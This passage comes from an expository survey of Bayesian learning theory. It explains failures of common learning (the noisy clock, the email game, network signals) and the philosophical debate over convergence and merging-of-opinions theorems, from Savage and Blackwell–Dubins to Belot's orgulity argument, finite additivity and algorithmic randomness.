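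If the signals are independent across people, anyone who sees a 1 assigns probability 0.96 to the other person having seen one too, so both can invest. If instead a good project gives both people a 1 with probability 0.72 and both a 0 with probability 0.12, each person's own signals are as accurate as before, but someone who sees one 1 and one 0 assigns only 0.94 to the other having seen a 1, and does not invest. Someone who sees two 1s therefore expects the other to invest only if the other has also seen two, assigns that probability 0.81, and does not invest either. As a result, nobody ever invests, even when both people have proof that the project is good.

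Correlation hurts because a person with few good signals infers that the other has few as well. With ten signals each, someone who has seen a single 1 assigns probability 0.999 to the other having seen at least one if signals are correlated, and 0.9999999 if they are independent. Both probabilities tend to 1 as signals accumulate, so for any cost below 1 the difference eventually stops mattering, in line with the 2008 theorem. Awaya and Krishna prove that less correlation is better once there are enough signals, but their result excludes public signals, and for a fixed number of signals near-perfect correlation may still be best.

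### The noisy clock

The 2008 theorem requires signals to be independent over time. In a later paper, Cripps and colleagues show that even a little dependence can prevent common learning.

The example is the noisy clock described earlier, in which both people see only blank, uninformative signals at first but almost surely learn θ in the end. Each period, the clock stays in its first state with probability 1 − 2ζ. When it leaves, one person, chosen with equal probability, sees one more blank signal while the other sees an informative one. From then on, both see informative signals that are independent given θ.

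Suppose Ann has seen t blanks followed by informative signals. Bob has seen either t − 1 blanks or t + 1. For him to have seen t + 1, the clock must have stayed in its first state for one more period, which makes this case 1 − 2ζ times as likely as the other. For t above 1, Ann therefore gives it probability

(1 − 2ζ)/(2 − 2ζ).

If the clock leaves with probability 10% per period, ζ is 0.05 and this probability is 0.47.

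Let the two values of θ have equal priors, and suppose one of them is common 0.6-belief at some date. Ann then gives probability at least 0.6 that it is common 0.6-belief. She also gives probability at least 0.47 that Bob has seen t + 1 blanks. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so both must be true in some possible history. In that history, Bob gives probability at least 0.47 that Ann has seen t + 2 blanks, and the same reasoning applies to him. Repeating the argument eventually leads to a history in which one of them has seen only blanks. That person still gives each value probability 0.5, so neither value can be common 0.6-belief.

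The argument works at every date. After a million periods, five of them blank for Ann, she and Bob are each practically certain of θ and practically certain that the other is too. The chain takes almost a million steps to reach someone who has learned nothing, but common belief requires every step to hold. In the joint project, Ann and Bob would never act if the loss were above 1.5.

Common learning still fails even when Cripps and colleagues add a little noise, so that any pair of signals can occur in any state. The two people lack a shared record of when the informative signals began. A bell that both heard when the clock left its first state would provide one. More generally, Cripps and colleagues prove that their two conditions for learning from hidden Markov signals, restarts and widely separated frequencies, also ensure common learning under some further assumptions, as long as the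 signal that marks a restart is public.

Private messages about what each person has learned do not reliably produce common learning. Steiner and Stewart find conditions under which the random timing of such messages destroys common learning that would otherwise have occurred.

### Infinitely many possible signals

Common learning can also fail when signals are independent over time but have no upper limit. The example in the 2008 paper builds on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game. In each period, there are no messages with probability θ, which is either 0.3 or 0.7. Otherwise, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's, and each message that arrives triggers an automatic reply. Every message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each person's signal is the number of messages their own computer sent that period. Both can learn θ from how often they see a 0.

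If Bob sees a 0, there is at least a 4% chance that Ann's computer sent a message that got lost. If either of them sees a positive number, there is a 47% chance that the exchange went one message further. A chain of beliefs like the one for the clock can therefore raise the number for the first period as high as needed, then the number for the second, and so on. Later steps may lower the earlier numbers, but not to 0 if they started high enough. The chain ends with someone who has seen a positive number in every period, which is strong evidence for 0.3. So if the priors are equal, 0.7 can never be common q-belief for q above 0.96.

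Every positive number favours 0.3 by the same factor of 7/3, so one large number is no better evidence for the lower value than a 1, although Liang explains the failure by a single very large signal. The chain therefore has to change the signals of every period. It could not do so if the numbers had a cap, because the earlier ones might fall back to 0 before it finished.

### Neighbours who share their signals

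Common learning can fail when people see overlapping sets of signals, even if each signal can take only finitely many values. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study an infinite network in which each person receives one signal and sees the signals of everyone within distance r. A risky action pays off only if the state is high and all of a person's neighbours take it too. Everyone learns the state as r grows, so r plays the role of time in models with repeated signals.

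When people are arranged on a line and each sees 2r + 1 signals, two neighbours share all but one of their signals. If signals have accuracy 0.7 and acting requires more than 70% confidence, nobody takes the risky action, however large r is. Each person thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the one new signal their right-hand neighbour sees is unfavourable. Moving 2r + 1 steps to the right replaces every signal, so the chain of beliefs reaches someone who has seen only unfavourable signals.

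On a two-dimensional grid, a neighbour sees 2r + 1 new signals instead of one. When the state is high and r is large, it is almost certain that about 70% of these signals are favourable, so this chain breaks. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that people on the grid can then coordinate with high probability. Neighbours on the grid differ by more signals than neighbours on the line, but each can predict the other's beliefs better.

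### When each person learns only part of the answer

All these results assume that everyone can learn θ. Cripps considers the case where each person can learn only which cell of their own identification partition contains θ. Two values are linked if at least one person cannot tell them apart, and values connected by a chain of links form a group. People commonly learn which group contains the truth, but nothing finer.

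In the earlier example with four values, agent 1 cannot separate θ₁ from θ₂, and agent 2 cannot separate θ₁ from θ₃, so the groups are {θ₁, θ₂, θ₃} and {θ₄}. This is the finest common coarsening of the two partitions, the most detailed grouping that never splits a cell of either. Cripps calls it the "join", but Liang calls it the "meet", the usual name in work on common knowledge, where "join" refers to what the agents would know if they pooled their information.

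The proof uses the same contraction, but when an agent cannot tell two parameter values apart, the contraction must hold under both. Suppose agent 1 sees a 0 in a share 1/2 + ν of periods, where ν is small. She expects agent 2's share to be 1/2 + ν/2 if θ₁ is true and 2/3 + ν/3 if θ₂ is true. In both cases, she expects his share to be closer to its predicted value than hers is to its own. For this step, Cripps needs the assumption that any two signals can occur together.

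Cripps states that people commonly learn a set of values if and only if it is one of these groups. Unions of groups also qualify. For example, the set of all four values is trivially common belief. The proof rules out any set that splits a group, because at least one person cannot learn such a set.

Suppose a joint project succeeds under θ₁ and θ₂ but not under the other two values, and each participant loses 2 if it fails, so that acting requires two-thirds confidence in success. The priors on the four values are the same as before. If θ₂ is true, both agents eventually become almost certain that the project would succeed. But agent 1 gives probability 0.8 to θ₁, under which agent 2 would be only 57% sure of success and would not act. Agent 1 therefore waits, and agent 2, who can work this out, waits too.

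## What convergence theorems show about rational belief

The people in these joint projects share a prior but see different signals. Philosophers and statisticians have long disputed the reverse case, in which people see the same signals but start with different priors. Bayes' rule determines how they revise their beliefs but puts few limits on their priors. Critics therefore object that any conclusion they reach is only an opinion.

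Savage replied in 1954 that shared evidence brings people with different priors into agreement. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues explain in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Savage understood objectivity as agreement about the truth. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage made the same case to psychologists, adding that people with different smooth priors will have almost the same posterior once the data are precise enough. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved similar results for hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough to express arithmetic.

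Disagreement can grow before it shrinks. In the running example, an observer with a prior of 0.5 on A and a sceptic with a prior of 0.01 start 0.49 apart. When the a's lead the b's by three, their posteriors are 0.93 and 0.11, a gap of 0.81. Once the lead reaches 11, the gap is below 0.01.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Savage's result assumes finitely many parameter values and i.i.d. signals. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement that holds without these assumptions and does not require a parameter.

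Let P and Q be Ann's and Bob's overall measures on infinite sequences of signals. After both have seen the history h_t, the largest difference between their probabilities is

d_t = sup |P(E | h_t) − Q(E | h_t)|, over all events E that concern the signals.

If Q gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under P, then d_t tends to zero almost surely under Q. If Ann and Bob agree on which events have probability zero, d_t tends to zero almost surely under both measures. Their predictions then converge for the whole infinite future, not only for the next signal.

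QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem with the likelihood ratio L_t = Q(h_t)/P(h_t). This ratio is a martingale under P. The assumption about events of probability zero ensures that it has a limit, L_∞, whose expected value given h_t is L_t. The distance between the two people is then

d_t = E[ |L_∞ − L_t| | h_t ] / (2L_t), with the expectation taken under P.

The numerator measures how far Ann expects future signals to move the ratio. It tends to zero because a long enough history almost determines L_∞. The denominator tends to a limit that is positive almost surely under Q, so the fraction tends to zero.

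QuantEcon's example has two people watching a coin of unknown bias p. The sceptic's prior density is 8(1 − p)^7 and the optimist's is 8p^7, so they initially put the probability of heads at 0.11 and 0.89. In a simulation with a true bias of 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss were only 0.011 apart after 600 tosses, but d_t had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. Their probabilities that the long-run share of heads would exceed a certain number close to the share so far still differed by 0.23. By QuantEcon's approximation, d_t is about 5.85/√t, so it takes about 340,000 tosses to reach 0.01.

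Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to this simulation. Both people give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65, so the theorem does not guarantee that their beliefs will merge if that is the true bias. QuantEcon uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to show that they do.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced a less demanding standard, weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next signal. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) reports that Kalai and Lehrer used merging to show that rational players of a repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. Beliefs can merge weakly without merging at all. Suppose Bob is certain that a coin is fair and Ann has a uniform prior on its bias. If the coin is fair, Ann's forecast for the next toss tends to 0.5, the same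 as Bob's. But at every date Bob is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half, while Ann gives that event probability zero, so d_t is always 1.

### Predicting the signals without learning the parameter

Two people can also agree about every future signal and still disagree about θ. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a coin that may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter and is biased two-thirds towards either heads or tails. An observer hears only how the tosses land. If Ann is 80% sure that the coin is a nickel and Bob is 80% sure that it is a quarter, they will come to agree about the bias and all future tosses but never change their minds about the denomination.

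This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers only events that concern the signals. If the infinite sequence of signals reveals θ, then "θ is A" is equivalent to such an event, so observers who come to agree about all future signals also come to agree about θ. If the sequence doesn't reveal θ, they can still disagree about it. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the learners are unsure how accurate their signals are, and they likewise come to make the same forecasts while disagreeing about θ forever.

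### Convergence without a deadline

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman objected that scientists only ever have finite evidence, so results about the infinite long run cannot explain why they agree.

For particular priors, we can often calculate how many observations are enough to bring two people's forecasts within a given distance of each other. The forecasts of QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist differ by exactly 7/(t + 9) after t tosses, however the coin lands, so they are within 0.01 of each other after 691 tosses. If both had started with opinions as firm as 100 times as much evidence would justify, the difference would be 700/(t + 900), and the same agreement would take 69,100 tosses.

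In the running example, if A is true, a sceptic with a prior of 0.01 on A has a 99.9% chance of being at least 99% sure of A after 100 signals. With a prior of one in a million, the chance is still 98%. But no fixed number of signals is enough for every prior. After 70 a's in 100 signals, someone with a prior of 10^−17 on A gives it a probability of only about 0.5%.

A whole group therefore has a date by which everyone agrees only if there is a limit on how extreme its members' priors can be. If all their priors on A lie between 0.01 and 0.99, everyone agrees once the two most extreme members do, because those two are always the furthest apart. If the group includes every prior strictly between 0 and 1, any two members eventually agree, but at every date some pair still disagrees almost completely. Cisewski and colleagues describe general results of this kind that Mark Schervish and Teddy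 Seidenfeld published in 1990. As a community grows to include more kinds of prior, the guarantee of agreement weakens and then disappears.

Earman's objection thus applies even to the simplest case, but in that case people can answer it precisely if they agree on a lower limit for the prior probability of the truth. In infinite-dimensional problems, the answer also depends on how prior probability is distributed near the truth, which is much harder to agree on or check.

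### Certain of success

Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that convergence theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it. This is not a problem when θ has finitely many identifiable values and the signals are i.i.d., because the observer then learns almost surely under P^θ for every θ. Someone who rejects the observer's prior can therefore still accept the guarantee. The same is true of a coin's bias if the prior gives every interval positive probability. The objection applies when convergence holds only for "almost every value under the prior", because the observer's prior then determines which failures to ignore.

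Belot uses this to argue that Bayesians must be arrogant. An observer sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it is eventually periodic, like the binary expansion of a rational number. The unknown parameter is the sequence itself, and every finite history is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, after any finite history, some continuation would put the probability of "eventually periodic" at one half or more and another would put it below one half.

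For example, suppose the observer gives probability 1/2 to the digits being fair coin tosses and divides the other half among a list of all the eventually periodic sequences. The first sequence on the list, all 0s, gets nine-tenths of that half, the second gets nine-tenths of the remainder, and so on.

Someone who wants to confuse this observer can start with ten 0s, which make the observer 99.9% sure that the sequence is periodic. They can then give a 1, then four digits that each contradict the most probable periodic sequence not yet ruled out. Each of these five digits cuts the remaining probability of the periodic sequences by at least 90%, but that of the coin tosses by only 50%. After these 15 digits, the observer's probability for "periodic" is at most 25%. The digits can then follow a periodic sequence with the same beginning until the observer is confident again, and the cycle can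 repeat forever.

Such sequences are typical in a topological sense. For any k, the sequences that make the observer change sides at least k times form an open set, because k changes take only finitely many digits. This set is also dense, because any finite beginning can be continued in a way that causes k changes. The sequences that cause infinitely many changes are exactly those that belong to all these sets, so the remaining sequences form a set of the first category. In this topological sense the observer fails on almost every sequence, even though, by the convergence theorem, the observer assigns failure probability zero.

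Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and that some of these exist however the sequence begins. Belot objects that Bayesians must be certain of success even when they know about this proof, but doesn't blame them for the failures themselves, since non-Bayesian methods fail in the same way. Changing the prior to succeed on some of these sequences doesn't help, because the new prior fails on others and assigns them probability zero.

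Belot argues against prohibiting open-minded priors, even though someone who is certain that the digits are coin tosses fails only on the periodic sequences, which are countable. His example is Saturn's moon Hyperion. Suppose the digits record, second by second, which of two points on its surface is closer to Saturn, and the motion may be chaotic or periodic. Chaotic motion can look periodic for a long time, so it seems unreasonable to insist that some finite record must permanently settle whether the motion is periodic.

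Simon Huttegger responded in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that convergence theorems should be read as claims about large but finite numbers of observations. In the example, the observer thinks the probability of favouring the wrong answer after 15 digits is less than one in 10,000. This claim is more modest and more useful than certainty about an infinite sequence. But the probability still comes from the observer's own prior, so Huttegger's reading makes the observer less arrogant without giving anyone else a reason to share the observer's confidence.

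#### Is topology the right standard?

Cisewski and colleagues object to the topological standard. With probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence in which the share of 1s tends to one half, but the set of all such sequences is of the first category. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of 1s keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. A rule against giving typical sets probability zero would therefore prohibit the ordinary model of a fair coin. A stricter rule, that every set of the first category must have probability zero, would require everyone to be certain that the share will swing this way, whatever they had seen so far.

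The running example supports them. In a topologically typical sequence of signals, the lead of a over b swings without limit in both directions, so the observer's posterior on A keeps returning close to both 0 and 1. By Belot's topological standard, failure would therefore be typical even here. But when A is true, such sequences have probability zero under P^A, which depends on how the signals arise and not on anyone's prior. Belot judges convergence by these chances when they exist. The topological argument matters only in problems like the binary sequence, where the only probabilities for sequences come from a prior.

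Cisewski and colleagues criticise two rules that Belot never states but that they infer from his examples. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, point out that Belot's argument requires modesty only to be permissible, not mandatory. Someone can accept the fair-coin model and still think it reasonable to have some doubt about succeeding at the periodicity problem. Cisewski and colleagues show that topology is a poor guide to how much doubt to have, but they do not explain why a rational person may have none.

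#### Giving up countable additivity

Convergence with probability one depends on countable additivity, the assumption that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. It rules out, for example, treating all the positive whole numbers as equally likely. De Finetti and Savage accepted additivity only for finitely many events. Howson (2024), in *Beyond Finite Additivity*, reports that de Finetti thought finite additivity was enough for sufficiently strong versions of the convergence theorems.

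In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) argues that Bayesians who reject countable additivity can allow people to doubt that their beliefs will converge to the truth. Elga's example is a coin whose long-run share of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. Cisewski and colleagues describe it as a coin that is certain to change its bias at some point but has probability zero of changing at any particular toss. The probability of heads changes either from 0.9 to 0.1 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

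Nine heads in ten tosses favour a long-run share of heads of 0.1 over one of 0.9 by 43 million to 1, so the observer becomes confident that the share will be 0.1. But if it is 0.1, most later tosses land tails, and the observer eventually becomes confident that the share will be 0.9. Elga concludes that this observer expects to be misled.

Cisewski and colleagues disagree, because at every date the observer is certain that the change has not yet happened and so always expects to have the right answer. They offer another example, in which the coin is fair before the change and has a bias of 0.1 or 0.9 after it. This observer stays at even odds forever and knows this in advance. Cisewski and colleagues accept that finite additivity allows such failures but doubt that the resulting beliefs are reasonable. Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend Elga's reply. Gong and colleagues (2020) argue that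 both proposals lead to "deceptive" beliefs, which converge to certainty in something false.

Giving up countable additivity also allows the expected posterior to differ from the prior. Suppose H has prior probability 1/2. If H is true, each positive whole number n is drawn with probability 2^−n. If H is false, every positive whole number is equally likely, so each has probability zero. Whatever number the observer sees, the posterior on H is 1. The observer knows this before looking, yet still gives H a probability of 1/2. The expected posterior is therefore 1 rather than 1/2, so posteriors are not martingales and the main tool for proving convergence no longer applies.

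Elga's reply shows that Belot's complaint applies only to Bayesians who accept countable additivity. But for most people, giving up countable additivity is probably worse than being certain that their beliefs will converge to the truth. The dispute doesn't affect Savage's original theorem, which uses only the weak law of large numbers and so holds under finite additivity.

### Which sequences lead to the truth

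Theorems that hold with probability one do not specify which sequences are the exceptions. Algorithmic randomness, a branch of computability theory, can identify them when the prior is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy.

Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence as one that passes every test a computer could run. For each n, a test specifies a set of sequences with probability at most 2^−n under the prior, and a program lists the finite beginnings that put a sequence in that set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets. Under the fair-coin measure, for example, the sequence of all 0s fails the test whose nth set contains every sequence that starts with n 0s. The binary digits of π fail a similar test, because a program can generate them. Claus-Peter Schnorr's weaker definition uses only tests whose sets have computable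 probabilities.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, prove that, for several classes of quantities that a computer can approximate, the observer's expectation converges to the truth on exactly the random sequences. The kind of randomness depends on the class. They also identify when the rate of convergence is computable, meaning that a program can take any margin of error and give a date after which the expectation stays within that margin of the truth.

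The 2025 paper by Huttegger and colleagues does the same for agreement between people. Suppose Ann has a computable prior that gives every finite history positive probability. Suppose another person also has such a prior, and the log likelihood ratio of Ann's measure to theirs has a bounded expectation under Ann's measure. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for Ann exactly when, for every such person, the KL divergences between their forecasts and hers for each successive signal have a finite sum. Their forecasts therefore converge to hers along that sequence. If the expected log likelihood ratio must also have a computable limit, the same condition characterizes Schnorr randomness instead.

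These results answer the objection that the theorem ignores an arbitrary set of exceptions. The observer's beliefs converge to the truth on the sequences that obey every computable statistical law implied by the prior, and a sequence that breaks one of these laws is surprising by the observer's own standards. But the laws come from the prior, and no finite history can show that a sequence is random. For a fair coin, the random sequences also form a set of the first category, so Belot's topological objection still applies.

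In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) examines how common Belot's problem is and identifies several classes of questions for which convergence is topologically typical. One easy question is whether a binary sequence ever contains a 1. If it does, the observer will eventually see it, so convergence can fail only on the sequence of all 0s. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which convergence is atypical. Zaffora Blando also describes topologically typical collections of sequences on which the observer's beliefs converge to the truth for every question in certain natural classes. Belot's argument therefore applies to certain complicated questions rather than to learning from an infinite sequence in general.

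### People who rule out different things

Agreeing on which events have probability zero means agreeing on much of a model. As Huttegger and colleagues note, people whose beliefs merge must already share some basic assumptions about how the observations arise.

A classical theorem shows how much Ann's and Bob's beliefs must have in common. Suppose every finite history is possible for both of them. Then Bob gives probability zero to every event to which Ann gives probability zero if and only if, almost surely under Bob's measure, the squared Hellinger distances between their successive forecasts have a finite sum. The forecasts of QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist differ by about 7/t, and the squares of these differences have a finite sum. If Bob is certain that the coin is fair and Ann has a uniform prior, their forecasts typically differ by about 0.5/√t. The squares of these differences add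 up to infinity, so Ann and Bob never agree about the long run, even though their forecasts for the next toss keep getting closer.

Suppose Ann now gives exact fairness a probability of 0.01 and keeps the rest of her prior uniform. Bob then gives probability zero to every event that she does, so if the coin is fair, they eventually agree about everything. Bob is certain this will happen, but Ann gives it probability 0.01. If the coin is biased, she becomes certain of that while Bob never does, and d_t tends to 1. Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* calls the general pattern the consensus-or-polarization law. If both people consider every finite history possible, then in the limit they almost surely agree completely or disagree completely.

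Cisewski and colleagues suggest a remedy, adapted from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Each person replaces their prior with a weighted average of everyone's priors, giving positive weight to each. Everyone then agrees on which events have probability zero, and each person can still give their own prior most of the weight. Suppose Ann and Bob return to their original priors and each gives the other's prior a weight of 1%. If 700 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, both are practically certain that the coin is biased. If 500 land heads, Bob is 99.96% sure that the coin is fair, but Ann is only 20% sure. Even if the tosses continue to split evenly, she needs about 150 million tosses in total to become 99% sure.

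With finitely many possible values and i.i.d. signals, people agree on which events have probability zero if they consider the same values, give each a positive probability and agree on how likely each signal is under each value. Someone who has ruled out A can therefore reach agreement by giving it a prior of just 0.001, though in the running example they would need about 20 more signals than with even odds.
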